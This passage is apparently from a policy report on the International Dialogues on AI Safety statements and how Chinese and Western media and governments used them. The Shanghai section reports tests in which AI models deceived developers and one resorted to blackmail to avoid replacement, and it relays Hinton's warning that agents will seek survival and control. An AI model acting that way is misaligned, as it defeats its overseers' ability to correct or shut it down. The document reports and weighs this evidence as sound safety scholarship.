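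Publicity in China is harder to trace. Searches for the dialogues' Chinese name (人工智能安全国际对话) and the statement's Chinese title (北京AI安全国际共识) found nothing published in March 2024 by BAAI, a university, a commercial outlet or party-state media. Coverage may well exist, because the searches did not cover the archives of Xinhua or People's Daily, and general search engines miss much of what Chinese institutions post on WeChat. The Chinese title means "Beijing International Consensus on AI Safety". Unlike the English title, it names the host city and does not mention red lines.

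State-run outlets did carry similar ideas that month. On March 19 Xue Lan told China Newsweek, a magazine run by the state's China News Service, that countries share an obvious interest in not losing control of AI. He suggested they could build global rules on that basis, as they have for aviation safety. A week later *Experts, execs stress responsible AI* (Cheng, 2024), in China Daily, covered the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, where speakers argued that only global cooperation can keep AI safe and that no country, "including the United States", can lead its development alone. State-run outlets could evidently write about international AI safety, and China Daily's coverage also served as an argument against American dominance.

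The earliest party-state mention that the searches found came sixteen months after the statement. Huanqiu's *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (2025), a report on the Shanghai dialogue by the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, briefly mentions the "Beijing consensus". According to Huanqiu, the scientists had called on the industry to put a 紧箍咒 on AI, the spell that tightens the band around the Monkey King's head in the novel *Journey to the West*. But the scientists had made most of their demands of governments. A reader would learn that Hinton and Yao wanted to restrain companies, but not that they also wanted international auditors to judge China's regulations. Such selective use would give a government unearned credit, though one passing sentence cannot have given it much.

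| Date | Outlet and headline | Named first | State ties disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 17, 2024 | Organizers' release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* | Bengio | Employers named, but not as state bodies |
| By March 18, 2024 | Financial Times, "Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks" | Hinton | Officials' attendance only |
| Week of March 18, 2024 | Silicon UK, "AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'" | Hinton | None |
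| Early April 2024 | AI Safety in China, "Dialogue of leading scientists achieves statement on AI red lines" | Bengio | Fu's former post |
| July 29, 2025 | Huanqiu, headline on the Shanghai dialogue | Hinton | None |

Tsinghua University, where several signatories work, has web pages on the Oxford, Venice and London statements, but searches found none on the Beijing statement. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an article about the London statement, does include the Beijing meeting in a list of all five dialogues.

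Several accounts made the dialogues look more official than they were. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, labels the IDAIS statement as "enacted" by a multinational initiative or organization. Concordia AI counted British government officials among the signatories, although the organizers' list has none. The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, but Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* placed it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its summit. These errors are small, and no government seems to have encouraged them, but they suggest that an unofficial text can gain status as people retell it.

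### The American sanctions of 2025

In 2025 the US Commerce Department put both Zhipu AI and BAAI on its Entity List of organizations it believes threaten American security or foreign policy interests. It listed Zhipu and nine related companies on January 16, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), their AI research was advancing China's military modernization.

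The Trump administration added BAAI to the Entity List on March 25, 2025. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security accused it of trying to acquire American goods to support military modernization, and of developing large models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". Exporters now need a license to send either organization anything covered by US export rules, and officials will presume that applications should be denied. The restriction on BAAI also applies to some goods made outside the United States.

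A committee of officials from several departments decides on additions by majority vote. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organization is involved in harmful activities or is at significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction. The department published its conclusions about BAAI and Zhipu without the underlying facts. It did not say when the alleged military work took place, so outsiders cannot tell whether that work had begun when Zhang Peng and BAAI's leaders signed the statement.

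Both organizations rejected the accusations. In a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs (2025), Zhipu called its listing baseless and promised to keep to "the highest safety standards". MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025) reported that BAAI described itself as a private nonprofit. That is an odd description of a state-funded laboratory, though "private" may refer to its legal form.

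BAAI also cited its work on safety, saying it had "actively engaged in international dialogues on AI safety" (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). A state-funded co-host was using its contact with foreign scientists to defend its reputation, and China Daily, a party-state newspaper, relayed that defense to readers abroad. This comes closer than anything in the coverage of March 2024 to showing harm from legitimizing a state-backed institution. But BAAI may also have had other meetings in mind, and its claim was true, since it had helped host a serious discussion of AI safety. Having done so doesn't rule out its having done military work.

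### What a sanction does to an earlier signature

BAAI and Zhipu were not yet on the Entity List in March 2024, so their later listings do not show that the Western scientists were careless. The scientists could have known about BAAI's state funding. A fair judgment of them also depends on what was public at the time about military work at either organization.

Their critics need not be that careful. Before 2025 a hostile senator could say that Russell had signed a statement with scientists tied to the Chinese state. Now the senator can say that he signed it with the leaders of two organizations that the US government accuses of helping China's military. The statement can therefore do its signatories more harm than before, although the text and the names are the same. Its omission of most military uses also looks worse in hindsight, because the accusations concern that subject.

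The listings also make it harder to carry out the joint safety research and exchanges of visiting researchers that the statement proposed. US export rules do not forbid anyone to meet BAAI's staff or sign a statement with them, but they cover unpublished technical information as well as goods, so some joint projects would now need a license. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted such damage after the first listing, as did The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) after the second. People from both organizations signed another statement in Venice in September 2024, but nobody from either signed the one in Shanghai in July 2025. The listings may have made one side or the other cautious, or the Shanghai hosts may have invited people from their own city.

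The scientists who met in Beijing had wanted access to world markets to depend on safety rules checked by international auditors. The United States instead restricted access unilaterally and for military reasons, and leaders of two of the restricted organizations had endorsed the red lines. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that signing such a statement earns no goodwill in Washington. But if signing did protect companies from export controls, they would sign for that reason, and their signatures would be poor evidence that they cared about safety.

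## The Shanghai statement of July 2025

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from July 22 to 25, 2025. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Andrew Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds large models. On July 26, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference, China's flagship AI event, in the same city. The government used the conference to present its own plans for governing AI.

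The organizers had picked a similar moment in 2023, when they released the Oxford statement the day before the British summit at Bletchley Park. Scientists can more easily reach officials and reporters who have already gathered for such an event, but its host may get some of the credit for the scientists' presence.

### Who attended and who signed

Fifteen of the 32 signatories came from Chinese institutions, and five of those worked for the two Chinese hosts. Yao, Xu Wei and He Tianxing held posts at the Qi Zhi Institute, while Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie were researchers at the laboratory, according to the list on the International Dialogues on AI Safety website. People with ties to Chinese and American AI companies also signed. Zhu Yibo co-founded the Chinese start-up Stepfun, Sam Bowman works at Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was an adviser to Elon Musk's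 xAI.

The signatories and attendees differed slightly. Yoshua Bengio signed but took part remotely, according to Huanqiu. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, attended but did not sign. A photograph in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) shows him talking publicly with Geoffrey Hinton on July 26, so he was evidently comfortable appearing with the signatories. He may have thought that his signature would commit the laboratory, although the leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI had signed the previous year's red lines.

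After the technical sessions, the scientists presented their statement privately to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, whom IDAIS does not name in its account of the meeting. In 2024 the organizers reported that officials were enthusiastic, but this time they described only what the scientists told the officials. Although the change may mean nothing, it leaves no public evidence of how anyone in government responded.

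### Evidence that AI systems deceive their developers

In their earlier statements, the scientists had mostly described future dangers, as Concordia AI pointed out. In Shanghai they wrote that some existing systems show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Capability means that a system can mislead its developers when told to, while propensity, which is more worrying, means that it tends to do so without being told.

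The signatories supported this claim with several case studies. Developers had already published such results. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test in which an engineer was about to replace it.

The signatories inferred from this evidence that more advanced systems may deceive people well enough to escape control. This inference is less certain than the evidence, because researchers had designed many of the tests to provoke bad behavior, and a model that schemes in an artificial scenario might not do so in ordinary use. But the signatories claimed only that "some" systems behave this way and that future ones "may" escape, and that possibility is worth taking seriously before an escape happens.

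### The three demands

The scientists first asked developers for safety assurance. Companies would have to evaluate advanced models rigorously, have testers deliberately try to make them misbehave, and monitor them before and after release. Gelonghui's *WAIC 2025*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, adds in its paraphrase that outsiders would carry out some of the assessments, developers would have to disclose risks, and it would be possible to switch a model off at any time. The off switch resembles the immediate shutdown that the scientists had demanded in Oxford but left out in Beijing.

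They also called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take. This is a looser standard than several of the Beijing red lines, which limit what AI is able to do. "Verifiable" means that outsiders could check whether systems comply. The evidence of deception is a problem for this proposal, because if a model can undermine its own developers' tests, a foreign inspector will struggle to confirm that it never crosses a line.

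An international body would coordinate standards and verification. Gelonghui described it as a permanent body for global oversight, which sounds much stronger. A coordinating body might help governments agree on a test but have no power over a government or company that failed it.

The remaining demand was for research on AI that is "safe by design", meaning that developers build safety in from the start instead of adding it to a finished system. Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, reported that Yao worried about this partly because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees that come with traditional algorithms, such as those that sort lists. The demand was therefore a research agenda that a regulator could not have enforced.

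### What China proposed the next day

On July 26 the World AI Conference released a plan with 13 proposals for international cooperation, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Its safety measures overlap with the scientists' demands but would require less of developers.

| Subject | Scientists' statement, July 25 | Chinese proposals, July 26 |
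|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory evaluations and monitoring | Shared testing platforms with mutual recognition; voluntary company commitments |
| Limits on AI | Verifiable global red lines | None among the plan's safety provisions as Concordia AI lists them |
| International body | One that coordinates standards and verification | A UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue; a new cooperation organization based in China |
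| Research | AI that is safe by design | More spending on interpretability, transparency and safety |

The officials must have drafted their plan before they could read the final statement, so the overlap is not evidence that the Shanghai statement influenced them. Earlier statements might have influenced them, or the two groups may have drawn on the same advisers and international debate. The plan also binds the government to little. Concordia AI noted that the conference issued it, rather than the central government directly, and found it unclear who would carry it out, because the government had not publicly named a body to do so.

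The two texts differ most clearly on testing. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, of the industry ministry's research institute CAICT, signed the demand for mandatory safety assurance. The day after the dialogue, the institute's head, Yu Xiaohui, led the release of an update to the voluntary safety commitments of December 2024. The update added a promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" but did not define those risks. Wei and Hu had signed something stronger than their institute was promoting, though they may have seen voluntary commitments as a first step towards binding ones.

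The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the dialogue's hosts, and Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It was the closest Chinese counterpart to the red lines. The framework includes red lines and earlier warning signs for dangers such as cyberattacks, self-replication and strategic deception, and researchers tested 18 leading models against them. It was more concrete than anything in the government's plan, but developers did not have to follow it.

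Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. TechNode's *China proposes new global AI cooperation organization, headquarter planned in Shanghai* (2025) reports that it would strengthen global governance, respond to the needs of developing countries and help close the gap in access to AI. Nothing in the announcement suggested that the organization would verify compliance with red lines. Because the premier proposed it the day after the scientists had asked for an international body, a casual reader could easily have mistaken it for a response to their request.

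Li and the scientists used similar language in places. Li said that humans should always control AI, and the Chinese title of the scientists' statement calls for "human control" of advanced systems. But according to Concordia AI, Li's main messages closely resembled those of his 2024 speech at the same conference. In the official summary of the speech, translated by Geopolitechs, he also cited Xi Jinping's wish for more "safe and reliable" AI products, which treats safety as a mark of quality. Chinese officials can also mean other things by control. DigiChina describes a 2026 essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal that seems to extend human control to preserving people's own judgment and power. A government could endorse "human control" in that sense without worrying much about a model that deceives its testers.

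### Hinton's visit

This was apparently Hinton's first trip to China. Chronic back pain keeps him from traveling often, but Gelonghui reported that he came because he was increasingly alarmed about how the world governs AI.

On July 24, during the dialogue, Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo. Yao also attended, as did Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, neither of whom signed the statement. The Shanghai Municipal Government's readout, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), describes the guests as experts attending the World AI Conference and doesn't mention the dialogue. It says that Hinton and the others praised Shanghai's progress, including its "governance mechanisms for AI".

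Guests at such meetings usually say something polite and have little control over what their hosts publish. According to Concordia AI's summary of the official account, the foreign guests also said that progress must go together with safety. The city's English readout included the compliment but omitted that caution. Anyone who read only that version would think that a leading critic of AI development had visited Shanghai and approved of what he saw.

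Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, during the conference. This time the official account recorded Hinton's view that AI poses several safety risks and must stay under human control. Like the account of the Chen meeting, it did not specify which risks they discussed. Loss of control was probably among them, since Hinton talked about little else in public that week.

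TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Raises Alarm on AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reports that in his July 26 speech, Hinton argued that AI agents will want to survive and will seek more control to achieve the goals people give them. He compared the situation to raising a tiger cub, which the owner must either train not to attack or get rid of. He said people will not get rid of AI because it is too useful. He therefore wanted the safety institutes of different countries to form a coalition and study how to make AI benevolent. He thought they could share that work without sharing research on how to make AI more intelligent.

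Chinese outlets reported the alarming parts of Hinton's message. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) includes his comparison of AI to a tiger cub, and China Daily's *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025) likened his fears to HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If the government had wanted only flattery, Hinton would have been a poor choice of guest.

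Official outlets did use the scientists to promote the event, though. *What can we learn from AI empowerment* (2025), a Shanghai Municipal Government page about the conference's value for global cooperation, shows portraits of Hinton, Yao, Mundie and Bengio. Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity site, published an account of the conference's safety session that lists Hinton, Yao and Bengio among those present. The account claims that international peers "highly praised" China's promotion of voluntary company commitments, but names none of them. A reader could easily attribute the praise to Hinton or Bengio, who had just signed a demand for mandatory measures.

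### Coverage of the statement

The statement got far less attention than the visit. A search for its Chinese name, 上海共识 ("Shanghai Consensus"), together with Hinton's and Yao's names, found one article in party-state media that was mainly about the statement, a July 29 report by Huanqiu. The article names all three hosts and relays the central warning, including the argument that AI systems' present deception points to a future loss of control. It says the scientists wanted governments and researchers to keep AI under human control, as the premier had also urged. It omits all three of their demands, including those for mandatory evaluations and an international body to help verify red lines.

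Chinese commercial media treated the statement as a detail of Hinton's trip. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025), published in the Shanghai business outlet Yicai, covered it in a closing sentence. TMTPost mentioned it in the second-to-last paragraph, just before the meeting with Chen. Gelonghui did summarize all three demands, in an article that ended by describing China as a rule-maker in global AI governance. Neither TMTPost nor Gelonghui named the Chinese hosts or mentioned any signatory's ties to the state.

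Western coverage of the statement seems to have been even thinner. Searches found no report like the Financial Times's on the Beijing red lines. The Italian cybersecurity site Red Hot Cyber reported that Hinton "and over 20 experts" had signed, but did not mention in that sentence that many of them were Chinese. The conference itself was a bigger story for foreign reporters. *'Marathon at F1 speed'*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News, presented the conference as China's claim to lead the world in AI and to be an alternative to the United States.

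The best disclosure came from people involved in the dialogue. Concordia AI told its readers that its chief executive had signed. But it listed Fu Ying without mentioning that she was a former vice foreign minister, as it had done in 2024. IDAIS listed her among the governance experts as "Madame Fu Ying".

### How much the place and date were worth

The host could have had most of these benefits without a statement, because Hinton's keynote, his photograph with the party secretary and the portraits on the city's website all depended on his being in Shanghai. The statement itself benefited the host mainly through its name. Chinese and foreign outlets called it the "Shanghai Consensus", which associates the city with an agreement on AI safety, whatever the agreement contains.

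The statement's wording was of little use to Beijing. Its demand for mandatory testing went beyond what the government proposed that week, which may be why Huanqiu left the demands out. China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025) reported a more convenient agreement, in which experts at the conference "reached a consensus" on coordinating AI governance, wording vague enough for almost anyone to accept. Dong (2025) was more skeptical of such agreement in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, which Fu Ying's center at Tsinghua published. Dong described scientists and policymakers nodding gravely at Hinton's speech and argued that the apparent consensus masked a deep paradox in AI governance.

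The date also mattered because on July 23 the Trump administration had published an AI plan about winning a race, and three days later Li called for cooperation in front of foreign ministers and prizewinners. Advisor Perspectives' *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies* (2025) found that the conference put the two strategies in stark contrast. Hinton's appeal for countries to work together suited China's position, although he had worried about AI for years and was not endorsing Li's plan.

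The dialogue's role in this is harder to judge. Hinton might have skipped the conference if the dialogue had been in Singapore, as might Stuart Russell and Gillian Hadfield, two signatories who spoke on a panel in the conference's main forum. If so, the dialogue's organizers helped bring prominent scientists to an event Li attended, even though official accounts of the conference barely mentioned the organizers. They could have held the dialogue in another month, but they would probably have reached fewer senior officials. Beijing's gain was limited, because the conference would have looked impressive without the dialogue's participants. The premier had also attended in 2024, and the 2025 audience included 12 winners of major international prizes.

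The clearest attempt to use a signatory's authority came in August, in an English article from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, which China Daily (2025) carried on its website. The article presented the government's action plan as a growing international consensus, cited Bengio for the view that AI products are global public goods, and argued for openness and wider access to the technology. Bengio may well have said this, but the statement he signed in Venice called AI *safety* a global public good, and he has warned that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic. Qiushi could have cited him this way even without his signature on the Shanghai statement.

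## The statements signed in Europe: Venice 2024 and London 2026

The third and fifth dialogues took place in Venice in September 2024 and in London in April 2026, without a Chinese host. State-backed laboratories helped host the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, where senior Chinese officials heard the results in private. On the whole, the European statements are no more critical of Beijing than those signed in China. This suggests that the Chinese participants, or the narrow subject of the meetings, shaped the texts more than the hosts did.

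### The Berggruen Institute and its guests

The Safe AI Forum held the Venice meeting with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, at the institute's building there, the Casa dei Tre Oci. The institute's president, Dawn Nakagawa, signed the statement, as the leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) had signed the statement from the meeting they helped to host.

The institute publicized the meeting in its own magazine, Noema, and, like Chinese hosts of similar events, evidently wanted it to sound important. Nathan Gardels, the magazine's editor-in-chief and a co-founder of the institute, reprinted the recommendations at length and cited the "historic significance" of a first consensus between scientists from East and West on regulating AI, although many of the same people had agreed on registration and red lines in Beijing six months earlier. He also argued that only "disinterested scientists"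 had the ethical weight to counter the technology companies, but the signatories included Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic.

On the first day, the scientists discussed early warnings of dangerous abilities, national AI safety institutes and ways to verify what developers claim. On the second, they presented their statement to policymakers and other guests. Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) names one guest, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The organizers' release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, mentions "former heads of state" but names none, so most of the audience in Venice is unidentified, as were the officials in Beijing.

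Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed alongside Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, a text that does not mention human rights, surveillance or censorship. Someone worried about legitimizing Beijing could reasonably object to this more than to anything the computer scientists did. As at the Beijing meeting, the narrow agenda may explain the omission just as well as Chinese sensitivities do, but this time there was no Chinese host to keep those subjects out.

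About a third of the signatories worked at Chinese institutions, compared with about half in Beijing and Shanghai. Most of the Chinese company executives who had signed in Beijing did not sign again, and more of the non-Chinese signatories held or had held public office.

### AI safety as a global public good

The Venice statement's central claim is that AI safety is a global public good. The scientists argued that if an AI system escaped human control, the damage would cross borders, so a country that prevents such an accident protects every other country. Each government is then tempted to let others pay for prevention. The scientists concluded that governments should manage these risks together and that many governments should fund safety research.

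The scientists also asked governments to "carve out" AI safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition to build more capable systems. It is unclear how far the two can be separated, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and possibly a better weapon. A technique for checking whether a developer ran the tests it says it ran helps a rival much less, so it is probably easier for rivals to share. The scientists wanted to fund both kinds of work.

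The claim is about *safety*, but several writers dropped that word. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) wrote in *AI could soon be beyond our control*, a report for the American magazine Fortune, that governments should think of AI itself as a global public good. Gardels wrote of "regulating AI as a global public good". The difference matters for policy because people who see AI as a public good will want to spread it, while making AI safe may require restricting it.

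The Communist Party journal Qiushi later cited Bengio in support of treating AI products as public goods, and this wording suited the Chinese government. It may still have been an honest mistake, since an American business magazine and the host's own editor had already blurred the same distinction.

### The three proposals

The first proposal, in the version IDAIS published, was for emergency preparedness agreements. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on registering models, disclosing information about them and reporting incidents. They would also agree on "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a response fixed in advance, and on a global plan for severe incidents. The body could later enforce its standards, for example by making market access depend on compliance. The scientists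 had proposed that penalty in Beijing, so the Chinese signatories supported it at home and abroad.

Under the safety assurance framework, developers would need to do only limited testing on models whose abilities fell below certain early-warning thresholds. For models above them, developers would have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe, as engineers do in other safety-critical industries. Outside auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records. For the most capable models, governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, and automated checks would shut a model down if someone used it in conditions that the safety case did not cover.

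This would shift the burden of proof from regulators, who would otherwise have to show that a model is dangerous, to developers, who would have to show that it is safe. The scientists admitted that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control very advanced systems. If applied strictly, the framework might therefore have blocked such systems until that science existed, though governments could have avoided this by setting the thresholds high or accepting weak safety cases.

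Under the remaining proposal, governments, philanthropists and companies would pay into global funds for independent research on safety and verification. The researchers would first look for ways to check a developer's test results without exposing its secrets. Later, their methods might let governments check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The scientists mentioned audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

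Such research might eventually make a secret training run easier to detect. But chips are a difficult place to start, because American companies design many of the most advanced ones and a Chinese official might suspect a monitoring mechanism of being an American back door. The scientists proposed that international teams develop such methods and try to break them. They also wanted many governments and philanthropists to fund the research so that it would be independent. The dialogues do not meet that standard, since all their known grants came from Western philanthropy.

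The statement exists in at least two English versions. In Noema's version, the research funds should eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development, the share that the scientists had demanded in Oxford and Beijing. In the IDAIS version, they should reach "a significant fraction". For the safety case, Noema's version requires the developer to show a low probability of harm, while the IDAIS version requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. One of the texts may be a draft. The change to the funding target would fit the doubts of Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, who signed both statements but had suggested a lower share in between. There is no evidence that he or any other Chinese signatory asked for the change.

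### How outlets reported Venice

The organizers released the statement on September 15, a week after the meeting. The New York Times published a report by Tobin the next day, and Fortune covered the statement a day later. Futurism, a technology site, also covered it. The statement received more Western attention than the Shanghai statement did the following year, even though Hinton's trip to China made the Shanghai meeting more unusual.

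The New York Times was also the most open about the Chinese participants' ties to the state, but it summarized the proposals less exactly. The report's subheading, as Portside reproduced it, said the scientists were calling for "an international authority to oversee artificial intelligence". They had asked for a body to coordinate national authorities, although it might later gain enforcement powers. Slashdot's *AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'* summarized the same report more accurately and mentioned the national authorities first.

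Fortune named three signatories (Bengio, Hinton and Yao) and described Yao as a mentor to successful Chinese entrepreneurs, but did not mention that he worked for a state university or that Fu Ying had signed. It also weakened the statement. Under the heading "Developer AI safety pledges", Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that developers would promise not to cross the red lines, whereas the scientists wanted governments to make developers prove that they would not. Huanqiu's report on the Shanghai statement ten months later also left out the demand for mandatory testing. This may not have been censorship, since Fortune's article shows that a reporter can weaken a demand without government involvement.

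Tsinghua announced the Venice statement in English and Chinese on September 18. Its English article matches the organizers' summary almost word for word. The Chinese article, Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), is a reprint from the WeChat account of the Safe AI Forum, a Western nonprofit. The nonprofit therefore wrote most of what Tsinghua told its readers, including the warning that existing efforts were not enough. The Chinese article opens with Zhang Ya-Qin, who headed the Tsinghua institute that posted it, which looks like a university department's ordinary promotion of its dean.

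### Whether governments used the statements

Zhang claimed in the organizers' release that the statements had become a "critical and credible source of references" for governments, including China's. If he was right, the dialogues had achieved one of their main aims within a year.

The best evidence would be an official document that cites a statement or repeats its distinctive wording, but the release mentions none. Zhang was speaking in September 2024, so he can only have meant the Oxford and Beijing statements. The most plausible Chinese candidate is the party leadership's vague call for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting. The timing fits Zhang's claim but is weak evidence for it, because Chinese regulators had their own reasons to want more supervision.

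The scientists' ideas could certainly have reached officials, since Xue Lan advises the State Council. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that works on the danger of extinction from AI, also notes that Xue, Zeng and Yao are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association. They could easily have passed on a statement they had signed, but this does not show that anyone drafting policy used it.

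The association partly matches what the scientists asked for in Venice. They urged governments to fund AI safety institutes adequately, and the association, China's counterpart to those institutes, appeared five months later, though without a visible budget. Chinese experts had already been pressing for an institute before the Venice meeting. The scientists also borrowed from governments and companies. They praised the institutes that states had set up after two intergovernmental summits, and they wanted their framework to build on developers' voluntary safety policies. An official text that resembles the Venice statement might therefore draw on the same sources rather than on the statement.

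Zhang's claim matters for both influence and legitimacy, and the statements could produce one without the other. If officials quietly used the red lines to write a testing rule, the scientists would have changed policy without giving the government any public credit. The government could also gain standing by praising the scientists in a speech, even if it changed nothing. A private reference of the kind Zhang described would be close to the best outcome for the Western signatories, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to confirm.

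### London and the turn to human attackers

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from April 17 to 19, 2026. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group whose director, Robert Trager, had signed the three previous statements. Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell signed again.

In Shanghai the scientists had focused on AI systems that deceive their developers. In London they focused on people who use AI to attack others, and discussed the loss of human control only in their closing paragraph. In the text that Tsinghua AIR published, they argued that AI lowers the skill attackers need to cause harm and increases the amount of harm they can do. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, an earlier text that Yao and Zeng had signed, makes a similar distinction for biology.

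The scientists considered cyberattacks the more urgent threat. AI systems could already do programming work in hours that takes expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The scientists predicted that within a year, non-state actors with very little capacity would have some abilities that only states used to have. They said some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could still limit it.

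Recent events probably made this warning more urgent. On April 7, ten days before the meeting, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026). The scientists did not name the model, but they recommended similar restrictions for others like it. Under their proposal, developers would give trusted defenders early access to fix flaws before a wider release, and would check the identity of anyone who wanted to use the most dangerous abilities.

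Fu Ying's center at Tsinghua had already discussed the topic in Munich in February with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organization. The center then published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its impact on international security"), a collection of essays by Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), including one on whether China and the United States can contain the risk. The London scientists had therefore chosen a subject that at least one Chinese institution close to former officials was willing to discuss with Americans.

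Their evidence on biology was more mixed. In two years, AI systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at designing laboratory procedures and solving laboratory problems. Models trained on genetic sequences had generated new, viable organisms. But by mid-2025, AI had helped non-experts with only "some steps" of laboratory work, well short of making a weapon, so the scientists expected the biological threat to arrive later. They wanted developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the data used to train open models. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, so that a terrorist could not buy the parts of a pathogen.

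### A legal compact and two responsible powers

The strictest demand in London was for a "legal compact". Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyberattack ability at which a developer must test a model before release and, if necessary, delay it. They would write these thresholds into law rather than rely on voluntary promises alone. The delays need not be permanent, and they matter most for models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall those.

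The scientists did not say who would be party to the compact. It could be an arrangement between each government and its own companies, which would need no treaty, or an agreement among governments. Either would go beyond the voluntary commitments that the Chinese industry ministry's research institute was promoting in 2025. Either would also be awkward for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which release their leading models openly. So the London scientists, like those in Shanghai, asked more of Chinese companies than official policy did.

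They gave the leading AI "jurisdictions" a special responsibility for coordination and named two, the United States and China. Like the Cold War comparison in the Beijing statement, this treats China as an equal, which its government wants. But if Beijing refused to share warnings about attacks, critics could point out that China's own leading scientists had said it had a particular duty to share them.

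The London statement calls for less outside scrutiny of governments than the Beijing and Venice statements. The scientists had first wanted international auditors to judge each country's rules, and later wanted ways for states to verify each other's claims. In London they asked each leading jurisdiction to build its own capacity to test models. They still wanted governments to share signs of attacks across borders, and they welcomed cooperation with Interpol, the international police organization. A government that resists foreign inspection could accept nearly all of this. The scientists may have decided that national testing, unlike international inspection, was achievable within the year they thought they had.

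### What the scientists left unsaid about states

The scientists presented non-state actors as the threat, which let them avoid discussing attacks by governments. They described dangerous abilities as having previously been "concentrated in states" and treated their spread as the problem, without addressing states' own use of them. They did not ask any government to stop using AI in its cyber operations.

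States were already using AI in cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reported that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents throughout their operations, from scouting targets to stealing data. The forum's list may be incomplete, because its leading members are American companies, all four countries are American adversaries, and the United States also conducts cyber operations. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that the International AI Safety Report 2026 also found state-sponsored attackers using AI. Bengio chairs that report, so at least he knew about the problem, which the London statement omits.

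The omission makes the text easier for both governments to welcome. Each can present itself as protecting against terrorists and criminals without answering for its own hackers. A critic of Beijing would say this gives China legitimacy, since Western scientists named it as a responsible power and did not mention the attacks that others attribute to it. An American worried about Washington's operations could make the same complaint about the United States.

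There are still good reasons for the narrower subject. Governments that attack each other may both want to keep such tools from terrorists, and a statement accusing China of hacking would have had no Chinese signatories. Many of the recommended defenses also work against any attacker. For example, replacing a hospital's old software makes it harder for both criminals and foreign intelligence services to shut the hospital down.

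The case for sharing information about vulnerabilities is weaker. A government warned of a flaw can fix it, but it can also exploit the flaw before others fix it. The scientists called for the leading AI jurisdictions to share this information without explaining how to prevent such exploitation. They were more careful about biology, writing that defensive research should avoid advancing offensive abilities as a byproduct.

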